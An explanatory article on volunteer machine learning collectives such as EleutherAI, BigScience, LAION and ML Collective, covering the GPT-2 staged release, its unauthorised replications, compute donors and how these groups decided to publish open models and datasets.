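# Volunteer machine learning collectives and the norms of releasing AI models: EleutherAI, BigScience, LAION and ML Collective

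## The collectives and what they released

A machine learning collective is a research group that is open to volunteers and works together online. Most of its members are not its employees. Since 2020, a few collectives have built and given away large AI models and training datasets of a kind that companies were keeping private. The best known are EleutherAI, BigScience and LAION. A fourth, ML Collective, trains researchers instead of building models.

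The background is a decision by the AI company OpenAI in mid-2020 to keep its new language model, GPT-3, on its own servers. A language model is a program that can write because it has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI described GPT-3 that May in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and people had difficulty telling its news articles from human ones. OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-2, in stages, starting with smaller versions and ending with the whole model. For GPT-3, it instead announced an interface on 11 June 2020 through which outsiders could use the model. This "text in, text out" service began as a two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text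 generator as an API* (2020).

One reason, OpenAI explained, was that selling access would help pay for its work. The company also wanted to be able to change access later, for example by cutting off a customer who used the interface for spam or harassment. In a blog post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, it called this "inherently safer" than an open release, where nobody could adjust access afterwards. This is a serious argument, and the collectives never fully answered it, but they built open alternatives anyway.

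### What there is to release

Most of the value of a model like GPT-3 is in its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training to improve the model's predictions. The training data are the text or captioned pictures the model learns from, and the training code is the program that adjusts the weights. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking anybody, while someone with only an interface has to send text to the owner's computer and read what comes back.

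Suppose a linguist wants to know how a model determines whether "sheep" is singular or plural in a given sentence. Through a text interface, she can type sentences and read the replies. With the weights, she can also read the intermediate numbers while the model processes "the sheep are", set some of them to zero, and see whether its next word changes. She can fine-tune the model too, which means training it further, perhaps on a few thousand pages of her own, and can give it new abilities or behaviors. Companies sell fine-tuning through interfaces, but they decide what material to accept and keep the altered copy. The linguist keeps her copy on her own disk, so nobody can withdraw it.

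All of that also applies to someone with worse intentions. If a model's makers have trained it to refuse certain requests, a person with the weights can try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and the makers cannot cut off that person's access by closing an account.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, commercial interfaces, downloadable and fully open. Most of the confusion is about the last two, since people call both "open source". A model has open weights if anyone may download them, even if its makers publish nothing about the data. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so another group can check what went into it and, given the money, build it again. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the benefits and risks depend on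 exactly which components are public.

Under gated access, the maker gives files only to people who apply, identify themselves or accept terms. One release can combine open and gated access. For example, LAION published the links and captions of its 2026 video dataset for everyone, but only research institutions that accept the terms of use can download the raw videos (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026, *LAION-BVD*).

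### The four groups

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat platform associated mainly with gaming. They wanted to replicate GPT-3, a model whose makers had withheld it. The server was first called LibreAI, and its later name comes from the Greek word for liberty. In an anniversary post, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that it was the height of the pandemic and the founders didn't have "anything better to do". According to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

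OpenAI had not released its training data, so EleutherAI first had to assemble its own collection of text, called the Pile. It then built two GPT-Neo models, which members regarded as practice runs and left on their hard drives for months before publishing. They were surprised that anyone cared. The next model, GPT-J, performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest English language model the public could download when it was released, with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. EleutherAI never built a model the size of GPT-3. It had the code and a promise of hardware from the cloud company CoreWeave, but then ran into a worldwide shortage of the chips it needed.

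BigScience reached full size in a very different way. In late 2020, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets, began talking with the two French public bodies behind Jean Zay, a state supercomputer with nearly 2,700 graphics processors. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), they soon began discussing training a very large language model in the open, because companies were training nearly all such models privately, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might hurt. BigScience was billed as a one-year workshop, but it started in May 2021 and ran for fourteen months. *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (Ding, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 1,000 volunteer researchers, who split into working groups on subjects ranging from engineering to data governance and law.

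BigScience produced BLOOM, a multilingual model slightly larger than GPT-3, and ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte text collection used to train it. It wrote an ethical charter to guide the work and released BLOOM under a licence that lists forbidden uses. EleutherAI's founders had started out wanting a large language model, whereas the BigScience organisers wanted to avoid what Akiki and colleagues call a "train first, ask questions later" approach.

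LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a German non-profit association that works more on images and audio than on text. LLM Reference, an online catalogue of models, dates it to 2021. Its best-known founder, Christoph Schuhmann, teaches physics and computer science at a high school. Helmholtz's *Artificial intelligence for all* (2023) lists Jenia Jitsev and Mehdi Cherti of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre as co-founders.

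LAION set out to fill a gap in the available data. OpenAI had released CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits a picture, but not the 400 million captioned pictures used to train it. LAION collected the same number from the public web. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reported that CLIP models trained on this collection matched OpenAI's or came close, and introduced a set more than ten times as large. Both sets contain captions and links to the pictures, not the pictures themselves. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, used parts of the larger set, and Google used the smaller one for its image generator, Imagen. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using LAION-5B only for academic research, but did not require this.

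ML Collective differs from the other three groups in having no flagship model or dataset, though its members publish papers. It grew from a group called Deep Collective that met at Uber from 2017. By June 2020 its members no longer worked together but kept holding lab meetings, and that August they took the present name, according to ML Collective's *Town Hall* (2021). They added a Discord server in December. ICLR, a machine learning conference, lists Rosanne Liu as co-founder and executive director. The organisation aims to give a "research home" to people who lack one, and offers reading groups, mentoring and some free computing. Phang and colleagues thought it more a hub for connecting researchers than a lab. It is useful mainly as a comparison, since it shows that a collective can be open to everyone without ever having to decide whether to publish a large model.

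The main releases of the other three, in order (parameters are the individual weights):

| Date | Release | Group | Contents and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year 2021 | The Pile | EleutherAI | English text, about 800 gigabytes |
| March 2021 | GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | Two language models, 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters |
| June 2021 | GPT-J-6B | EleutherAI | Language model, 6 billion parameters |
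| 2021 | LAION-400M | LAION | About 400 million image links with captions |
| Early 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Language model, 20 billion parameters |
| 2022 | LAION-5B | LAION | 5.85 billion image links with captions |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | Multilingual language model, 176 billion parameters |
| 2023 | Pythia | EleutherAI | 16 language models, 70 million to 12 billion parameters |
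| August 2024 | Re-LAION-5B | LAION | About 5.5 billion image links with captions |
| June 2025 | Common Pile v0.1 | EleutherAI and partners | Openly licensed text, about 8 terabytes |
| August 2026 | LAION-BVD | LAION | 80 million videos, 13.5 million hours |

The collectives stopped racing to build larger models in July 2022. Pythia's largest model is smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B. Its purpose was to let researchers study how a model learns, so EleutherAI published the models with snapshots taken during training. Two of the four later entries redo earlier datasets. LAION made Re-LAION-5B after the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported in December 2023 that more than 1,000 links in the original pointed to known or likely child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to Data Phoenix's *LAION introduced Re-LAION 5B, a relaunch of the popular dataset*. EleutherAI made the Common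 Pile in response to years of copyright disputes over the Pile.

### The groups in 2026

EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with "a dozen or so" regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Staff slightly outnumber these regulars, so "collective" is a loose description, but most of the work still happens on its public Discord server. As other organisations began to release large models, the institute moved from building them to studying them. It works on openly licensed data, on how models learn, and on safeguards that survive fine-tuning by someone who has the weights. It says its models have been downloaded more than 100 million times.

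BigScience no longer exists as a project. Ding and colleagues found that its members continued to collaborate after the workshop ended, but less intensely. BLOOM remains available from Hugging Face, which agreed in August 2026 to be acquired by the chip maker Nvidia.

LAION is still a non-profit association and says it is funded by donations and public research grants. It also still produces datasets, including a new audio collection and LAION-BVD, which holds about eighteen times as many hours of video as InternVid, the largest earlier dataset of its kind. Its work looks more like ordinary academic research than it used to. The LAION-5B paper of 2022 had sixteen authors, thirteen of whom gave LAION as an affiliation. The LAION-BVD paper had twelve, of whom five did, and most of the others came from universities and research institutes in Tübingen.

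ML Collective has changed the least, and volunteers still run it entirely. *The ML Collective Open Collaboration Social @ ICLR 2024* (Liu, Entezari and colleagues, 2024) reports that its Discord server grew from about 2,100 members in October 2021 to more than 6,000 by 2024.

The early releases did not look very important at the time. On 21 March 2021 Sid Black told the EleutherAI server in a few lines that the GPT-Neo weights were up, and linked to a notebook for fine-tuning the models on one's own data. Even a release this informal implies answers to several questions, whether or not anyone has considered them. They include who decides to publish the files, who paid for the computers, and why publishing would do more good than harm. Others are on what terms strangers may use the model, what data went into it, and whether anyone had the right to use that data. If the model can do damage,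 there is also the question of what safeguard remains once a stranger has the weights.

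## GPT-2 in 2019: a staged release and its copies

More than a year before GPT-3, OpenAI tried a compromise between publishing a model and keeping it closed. It had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a few lines of text coherently for a page or more. OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that a good passage usually took a few tries, and that about half the attempts were reasonable on subjects the training data covered heavily, such as Brexit.

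AI researchers at the time usually published their code and weights along with a paper. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger models. OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the larger models to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

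OpenAI's staff also had a motive that had less to do with GPT-2 itself. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who had tested the model by generating fake news about Theresa May. The results alarmed him, but he also saw withholding the model as "a symbolic thing". He expected AI to improve quickly, and thought researchers needed to start changing their habits while doing so still looked silly, or they would not be ready to handle a dangerous model in five years.

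### How the staged release worked

The term "staged release" came only in May, when OpenAI updated its announcement. The procedure was to publish a small version, watch what people did with it, study the risks of the larger ones, and then decide about the next size up. There were four sizes:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
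| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detecting machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text and an updated report |

Research groups at four institutions could study the larger models before their public release. One group, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said in November that the small difference between the top two scores made it more willing to release the largest model. Staged release is meant to work this way, with evidence about one size informing the decision about the next.

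But the delay lasts only until someone else publishes an equally good model. Suppose ten groups can build a copy, and each is 90% likely to wait for OpenAI. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten wait is about 35%. With thirty groups, it is about 4%. A leak also ends the delay. Stability AI tried to release the image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the company opened a hosted version.

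In 2019 many groups could have built a copy of GPT-2. Most of the methods were already public, and Shevlane puts the cost of the computing at roughly $25,000 to $50,000. He also points out that the field was scattered, with one big conference in 2020 accepting just over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations, many of them universities with little power to stop a researcher from publishing. OpenAI said from the start, in February 2019, that others could reproduce its results, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so.

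### Connor Leahy changes his mind

One of the people who tried was Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Munich, who would co-found EleutherAI a year later. On 6 June 2019 Leahy (2019) announced that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter model and planned to publish it unless someone persuaded him not to.

Leahy told Shevlane that the project took around 200 hours. He had never worked with this type of model before, and thought that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same. He said the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need". The hard part was getting enough computing power. He had free access to Google's chips through a programme called the TensorFlow Research Cloud, but they didn't have enough memory, and he had more or less given up when the programme's staff wrote to ask for feedback. He told them what he was trying to build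 and what it would take, and they gave him a much larger machine. He estimated that the computing he used was worth about $43,000.

Leahy tried to replicate GPT-2 partly because he thought OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed. He also admitted that the secrecy was part of the attraction, since it was "much cooler to do something scary". A public warning about a withheld model may put off established researchers, who have reputations to protect, but attract people who enjoy getting at whatever is off limits.

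Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his announcement, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, and some of GPT-2's developers. Clark argued, in more detail than OpenAI had in public, that people could use the model to do harm, and he brought up Russia's disinformation campaign on social media during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy found Clark friendly and came away more worried about misuse, but he still meant to publish.

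He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris conceded most of Leahy's case. He didn't think that releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm, because a machine that generated "babbling text" was a small danger compared with the AI systems that might come later. But he worried that the developers of those systems might rush them out before making them safe. OpenAI had set an example of taking time over a release, and he thought other researchers should support it.

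Leahy reversed his position immediately. He said he didn't want to be the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm. On 13 June, a week after his first announcement, he wrote that he would not release the model.

Shlegeris's argument plausibly persuaded Leahy where Clark's had failed because it works even if GPT-2 is harmless. A harmless model is a good one to practise on, since little is lost by waiting. Clark's argument depended on how harmful GPT-2 was, and Leahy could reasonably doubt that it was very harmful, or that his copy would make much difference when others could build their own. Leahy may also have listened to Shlegeris because he greatly admired the institute's work.

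His model also turned out to be much worse than he had thought, and far worse than OpenAI's largest. Rowan Zellers, who had led a similar project, told Shevlane that Leahy got nearly everything right but trained on too little data. In an *Addendum* to his decision, Leahy accepted that releasing his model would have had less impact than releasing the original. He thought it might still save someone some of the computing needed to build a better one, and that its quality didn't affect his main argument. That is consistent with what Shlegeris had told him. But it is easier to withhold a poor copy than a good one, so the case is weak evidence of whether the norm could have stopped someone with a working copy from releasing it.

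### Three releases that undid the scheme

Zellers's own project, Grover, had come out in late May. He and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained a model of GPT-2's size specifically to write fake news, so that they could study how to detect it. They partly followed OpenAI's example and did not put the weights of their largest text generator online. But they published the training code, which OpenAI had not, and shared the weights with researchers who asked by email, after Zellers had looked up their names on Google.

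Zellers thought keeping such models from researchers was the bigger danger. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) reports that the largest Grover model distinguished its own articles from human-written ones with about 92% accuracy. Accuracy fell below 81% when the detector was smaller than the generator, which is a defensive reason to make the largest model available. Training that model cost about $25,000, which a determined propagandist could afford.

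A detector helps only if websites run it and their users care about the result, whereas anyone with the generator can use it at once. The detector also has to be extremely accurate, because most of the text it checks will be written by humans. OpenAI estimated that a working system might need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but its own research suggested that existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s. Zellers (2019), in *Why We Released Grover*, suggested that reviewers might study the code of a smaller model and vote on whether to release the larger one. He admitted that the idea had problems, but thought the status quo was unsustainable.

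When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model on 20 August, it noted that nobody had yet published a full-size model and concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that they adapted Grover's training code and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. In tests of predicting text, their model generally did slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest.

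The pair had no previous experience of language modelling. They presented this as evidence that OpenAI's strategy could not work, because if two master's students could copy the model, many other people could too. They put the cost of training it at about $50,000. Gokaslan later told Shevlane that a patient person could do it for less than $10,000.

They had at first only wanted to study GPT-2, but OpenAI had not given them access. Zellers's group built Grover for a similar reason. He recalled that OpenAI had offered them only a restricted demonstration of a smaller version of GPT-2, which was no use for the research they had in mind. The tight limits on access thus helped prompt researchers to build copies, which made the limits ineffective.

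Then in September the software company Salesforce published CTRL. With 1.63 billion parameters, it was "the largest publicly released language model to date", according to *CTRL* (2019). It was also easier to steer than GPT-2, because a user could ask for text in a particular style, such as that of posts on Reddit's conspiracy theory page. The licence was very permissive. Salesforce asked users not to use the model to promote violence, hate or other harms, but acknowledged that the request had no legal force.

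Salesforce justified the release partly by arguing that scientists cannot be expected to restrain themselves. It also stressed that it had sought review from experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies. But a member of the Partnership's staff told Shevlane that they had given Salesforce a list of questions to consider and had not recommended publication. Salesforce answered the questions privately and, when Shevlane asked to see the answers, said they were confidential.

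Grover's developers released their largest generator the same month, on the grounds that similar models were now available. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November and said it was completing its original staged-release plan as a test case. However, the senior employee Shevlane interviewed acknowledged that the copies had contributed to the decision.

### Why Google gave away the computing

Grover, Leahy's model, the Brown model and CTRL were all trained on Google's cloud. Leahy and the Brown students got the computing for free. The students used about $500,000 worth of it to train ten versions of their model, and the first version turned out to be the best.

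Shevlane attributes this generosity to Google's competition with Nvidia, the leading seller of chips for AI. Programmers have to adapt the code for training a large model to a particular kind of chip, so if the best public code runs on Google's chips, anyone building on it will find it easiest to rent those chips. Gokaslan told him that GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for them, because for a while training such a model on anything else took a lot more programming. Nvidia responded in August 2019 with Megatron, an 8.3-billion-parameter model of the same type. Nvidia published the training code, which helps to sell chips, but not the weights.

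Google has not confirmed this motive, and Leahy had a different theory, that somebody on the team found it funny. But the commercial explanation fits better with what happened next. According to Gokaslan, the head of the programme was happy to help the Brown students but asked them to release their model quietly, because he didn't want newspapers reporting that Google was handing out "dangerous compute". Google had paid for the students to copy OpenAI's model, but a few months later researchers in another part of the company trained a chatbot and withheld its weights, citing safety and bias.

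### Who followed the norm

Several companies waited for OpenAI. Hugging Face, which later helped to start BigScience, trained its own version of GPT-2 and announced that it would not release a larger model before OpenAI did. One of its employees told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from its work. The Israeli company AI21 Labs also held back, although it thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. In early 2020, Microsoft did not release the weights of a 17-billion-parameter model. A senior OpenAI employee thought that Nvidia had withheld its weights to avoid bad publicity.

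These reasons apply mainly to insiders. A company has a reputation, lawyers, a process for reviewing papers, and managers who can tell a researcher not to publish. It also wants to stay on good terms with other companies. A student using borrowed computing power has few of these concerns. OpenAI reached one such student, Leahy, only because he had announced his plan in advance and written to the company himself. The Brown students emailed GPT-2's developers with technical questions, got no reply, and never discussed their release with OpenAI's policy staff. Salesforce didn't discuss its release with them either, so even companies didn't always cooperate.

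Shevlane still counts the staged release as a partial success. He estimates that it took four to seven months before a malicious user could download something comparable to the full model. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that the delay hadn't been particularly useful, because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. Clark defended the staged release on similar grounds, saying that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

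In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no sign that they were writing the code to use it that way. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) concluded that the threat from less skilled users was less immediate than OpenAI had thought. They were more cautious about governments and sophisticated criminals, whose activities would not show up on the public forums they monitored. The evidence came mostly from a period when the public had only the smaller versions, so it could not show that releasing the largest one in February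 would have been safe.

Solaiman and colleagues also accepted that keeping GPT-2 secret would no longer work, since a motivated person could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had already published. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 training a model of its class from scratch cost around $20. GPT-3 was much harder to copy because it took more than 100 times as much computing as GPT-2. Anyone replicating it would need far more computing than Google had given Leahy.

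## Who made the decisions, and who paid for the computing

EleutherAI's founders started with the free Google chips that Leahy could still use after his attempt at GPT-2. These were enough to train the GPT-Neo models and GPT-J, but the group concluded that training a copy of GPT-3 on them would take at least two years, according to VentureBeat. It needed a donor with more hardware, and because donors usually want something in return, the decision to release a model depended partly on whoever owned the computers.

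### How a project ran at EleutherAI

Anyone can join EleutherAI's Discord server, and there is no formal membership. Phang and colleagues explained in 2022 that people belong if they consider themselves members. Moderators and administrators had a few private channels, but everyone on the server could read the rest, including the ones where people planned projects.

A project usually began when a new paper or an earlier experiment gave someone an idea. That person often ran the first tests alone, then looked for volunteers on the server. Once they knew what they wanted to do, they could ask for a share of EleutherAI's computing power and perhaps their own channel. Other people followed the channel like a newsletter and sometimes offered to help with a bug. When the work was finished, someone announced it to the whole server.

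Nothing in this procedure requires anyone to approve a release. Phang and colleagues say that EleutherAI thought seriously about releasing its major models and datasets, but they don't say who had the last word. Some people clearly had more power than others, since somebody controlled the shared computers and somebody had the finished weights. When Leahy and Black stepped down as leaders, Leahy wrote in a statement that EleutherAI published that he was handing "full control and responsibility" to friends. That suggests the founders could have stopped a release, although they had set up the group to make one.

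EleutherAI's decisions could be informal. In 2021 the GPT-NeoX-20B team finished its final checks and started training "without any dissenting responses at the time", as EleutherAI later recalled. The team had forgotten to arrange enough storage for the snapshots they wanted to keep, and the run crashed more than once when the disk filled up. They also left the page that tracked the training public, without announcing it, to see who would notice. As far as they could tell, the first person to notice was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan.

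Phang and colleagues acknowledged that this openness carried a risk. Some research can help people do harm as well as good, and EleutherAI could not screen every conversation for such research the way it could assess a finished model, so it relied on its members to be careful about what they posted. A company can wait until the end of a project to decide what to publish, but by then EleutherAI had already made most of its code and reasoning public, and the main thing it could still withhold was the weights.

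### What Google and CoreWeave wanted

Google offers its chips through the TPU Research Cloud, the programme that had helped Leahy in 2019 under an earlier name. According to Google's *TPU Research Cloud* page, participants should give Google detailed feedback, follow its AI principles and share their research through papers, open-source code, blog posts or other means. A group could meet these terms without publishing any weights. GPT-J probably benefited Google commercially in the same way as the copies of GPT-2, because it came with new code that EleutherAI had written to train it on Google's hardware.

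CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computers for graphics and machine learning, approached EleutherAI and offered it hardware. EleutherAI announced the deal the day after it published the Pile. Stella Biderman, who would later run the organisation, told members of its Discord server that CoreWeave would provide enough hardware to train a model the size of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", make a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights for anyone to use. Neither side would pay the other. In its anniversary post, EleutherAI quoted her as saying that the group had already planned to make the smaller version and publish the weights.

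VentureBeat reported that CoreWeave wanted a model its customers could use and offer to others. OpenAI had licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, so a small cloud company could not host it. Anyone running a free, comparable model would still need to rent a computer, perhaps from CoreWeave. EleutherAI had no plans to sell access itself and expected CoreWeave and others to do so. Biderman said CoreWeave was excited about open-source code and "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

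I would not call this a corrupt bargain, since both sides wanted the same thing and said so openly.

Before the model existed, EleutherAI had promised the company supplying the machines that it would publish the weights. If its members had found a good reason after training to withhold them, they would have had to break that promise.

The donors also got a head start. EleutherAI (2022) announced GPT-NeoX-20B on 2 February 2022 but delayed the public download by seven days to thank them. During that week, people could try the model through GooseAI, a service run by CoreWeave and Anlatan, the maker of an AI story-writing product. OpenAI had also made the public wait for the full weights of GPT-2, but it used the delay to study misuse. EleutherAI spent the week testing its model and writing a paper in what it called a "mad dash". It had announced the release date so widely that it felt bound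 to keep it, and it did. The week probably made little commercial difference to CoreWeave, but the group was willing to delay a release for a donor's benefit.

### BigScience, where consensus met a deadline

BigScience began as an application for computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The organisers emphasised openness, inclusion and responsibility in their request, according to Akiki and colleagues. Like EleutherAI, they committed to an open project before they had a model.

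BigScience started with ten proposed working groups and ended up with thirty. Each had a few chairs, and participants could join several groups or start new ones. Most discussion took place on Hugging Face's company Slack, a workplace chat system, where volunteers had guest accounts. Phang and colleagues pointed out that the Slack was invitation-only, so outsiders couldn't follow the work as they could at EleutherAI. BigScience did make its working documents readable by default.

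The groups were supposed to decide by consensus. Before going ahead, they had to address every concern raised by people who were directly affected by the decision or had relevant expertise. The chairs held a call every two weeks and had to make sure the right people knew what was under discussion. This was more demanding than EleutherAI's approach to starting GPT-NeoX-20B, because someone had to find the people who might object.

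Deciding by consensus is also slow, and BigScience could use the supercomputer only for a limited time. The participants therefore governed, sourced, prepared and analysed the data in parallel as far as they could, with mixed success. Ideally, they would have agreed on governance before looking for sources, and found the sources before preparing and analysing the text. Hugging Face often contributed resources to help the groups make decisions by a deadline. Two of its employees also served as programme managers, one of them full time. Akiki and colleagues thought it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved as much without the company's help. Three of the seven authors worked at Hugging Face, but the admission is still awkward for a project that was proud of running on consensus.

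Akiki and colleagues describe no final vote on releasing BLOOM and do not identify anyone with a veto. The consensus rule implies that a participant with a serious objection could at least have delayed the release. Hugging Face was probably in a stronger position to stop it, since it ran the chat, employed the programme managers and owned the website that would host the model. The supercomputer's operators could have ended the training by withdrawing access. BigScience was not a legal entity, so it had no board that a dissatisfied volunteer could appeal to.

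BigScience's organisers considered creating a legal entity but decided it would take too long. Staying informal made it easier for company employees to join without their managers' approval, although some companies' legal departments were less comfortable with the arrangement. It also meant that BigScience could not pay contributors or cover costs other than computing, such as data licences.

More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from only 365, or about 30%. They came from 38 countries, with the largest group living in the United States. Only 24 people answered a survey at the end, so it is a poor guide to what the rest thought. They liked the openness and rated communication highly within their groups but much lower between groups. People who joined late had trouble finding their way around. Most suggestions for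 next time were for "a bit more steering", earlier entry and more funding. Akiki and colleagues also accepted that training a multilingual model would have taken far fewer people. The project recruited more so that it could study the model's social effects and give more people a say in how it was built.

The French institutions' benefit is less obvious than CoreWeave's. BLOOM gave them a prominent example of what their supercomputer could offer AI research. Publishing the results also makes it easier to justify spending public money on them. Hugging Face gained contacts with hundreds of researchers and a well-known model for its website. It also traces its team on machine learning and society to BigScience.

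### LAION's private server

Much less is public about how LAION makes decisions. It had an open Discord server in 2022, but Phang and colleagues reported that its members used private threads heavily and also had a second, entirely private server, where they did a substantial amount of research before making it public. Phang and colleagues were explaining why EleutherAI was more open than its peers, so they had a reason to stress the difference, but their description is quite specific.

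LAION invites people to contribute code, research, computing resources or money. In its public description of itself, it does not explain who approves a dataset or who can block its release. As a registered German association, it must have a board to represent it legally, and the board could presumably block a release. It is unclear whether the board ever reviewed a release before publication.

Stability AI supported both LAION, whose work it needed for Stable Diffusion, and EleutherAI. Its support helped revive EleutherAI in late 2022. A donor to an open group can see who is good at the work and offer them a job, and by then Stability AI had also hired most of the people at EleutherAI with experience in image generation. The company supported them in publishing their work, but the research gradually moved off EleutherAI's server.

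Google, CoreWeave, Hugging Face and Stability AI all had commercial reasons to want more open models or data, so they had little incentive to argue for withholding anything. That doesn't make their support suspect, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep GPT-3 closed. Google required participants to follow its AI principles, and the BigScience organisers had promised responsibility in their grant application, but none of CoreWeave's three conditions, as Biderman described them, concerned safety.

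### ML Collective

ML Collective needed much less hardware, and it grew out of layoffs at Uber. In May 2020 the company announced about 6,700 job cuts and said it would wind down its AI Labs, according to Synced's *Ex-Uber AI Chief Scientist Zoubin Ghahramani Joins Google Brain Leadership Team* (2020). Jason Yosinski and Rosanne Liu, the founders of Deep Collective, moved the group out of Uber that year and renamed it ML Collective.

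Liu had been looking for another research job and getting rejected. In Weights & Biases' *Rosanne Liu*, a podcast interview published in early 2021, she said that no employer offered the working environment she wanted, so she decided to build one. She hoped to attract people the big laboratories tended to overlook, such as programmers without a PhD or scientists moving into AI from another field. They could keep their jobs and do research on the side, the way some people make art.

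The organisation had no central manager. Any member could start and lead a project, then join someone else's as an ordinary participant. At meetings every two weeks, members discussed their research and Liu introduced people who seemed to think alike. She said that if she had to judge the organisation by one number, it would be the number of new collaborations. She expected research to go more slowly this way, because strangers need time to get used to working together. Nobody was paid, and Liu spent half a day designing a logo when she could have been doing research.

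ML Collective's weekly reading group, "Deep Learning: Classics and Trends", is older than the organisation itself. Liu has organised it since 2018, according to Google Research. Every Friday one person presents a paper so that the others don't have to read it, according to ML Collective's *Deep Learning Classics and Trends* page. By 2024 the organisation's email group had more than 3,000 members, Liu and colleagues reported.

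There are also "research jams", where junior researchers present unfinished work and others bring one-page proposals for projects that a beginner could take on. Experienced researchers hold office hours, and ML Collective helps people find free computing for their experiments. Liu said in the interview that it relied partly on donated computing credits. The sums are small compared with those of the other groups. ML Collective (2025) tried to raise $20,000, or about $800 each, to send 25 researchers from Nigeria and Ghana to a machine learning conference in Rwanda. That total is less than half of what Leahy thought the computing for his copy of GPT-2 was worth.

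ML Collective has very little direct bearing on the norms of releasing AI models. It has no large model to publish, so it has no record of release decisions to compare with EleutherAI's or BigScience's. It also hasn't had to negotiate with a company for the hardware to train such a model.

*Open Collaboration in ML Research* (Ng, Gu and colleagues), the outline of a conference event that Liu and Yosinski helped to organise, argued that free papers, courses and code were only part of making research accessible, and that people also need to practise with mentors and colleagues. The same is true of releasing weights. A student who downloads a 20-billion-parameter model may have no computer that can run it and nobody to ask what to try first. This affects how many people benefit from a release, but it does not settle whether the release is safe.

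### From volunteers to staff

EleutherAI's volunteers had more experience, but they were hard to keep. Phang and colleagues wrote that people would start a project with enthusiasm, then drift away or deliver their part late. Working in public also made it easy for others to publish the group's ideas first. A company with more computing power could read about an experiment on the server and finish it sooner. Members sometimes cited their own tweets to show that they had the idea first. They decided to accept the problem as a consequence of working in the open.

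After GPT-NeoX-20B came out, EleutherAI went so quiet that some members wondered whether it was over. Leahy and Black had left to run Conjecture, a company that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Others had joined OpenAI or Stability AI. According to EleutherAI, people wanted to be where the activity was, so each departure encouraged more.

Leahy had concluded that it was difficult to get people to do boring work without paying them. EleutherAI joked that he had founded a company so that he could legally force his employees to cover the walls with pictures of geese, a running joke on the server, and "to not share infohazards", meaning information that is dangerous to spread. An employer can write confidentiality into a contract, but a Discord server like EleutherAI's can do little more than ban someone who has already posted the information.

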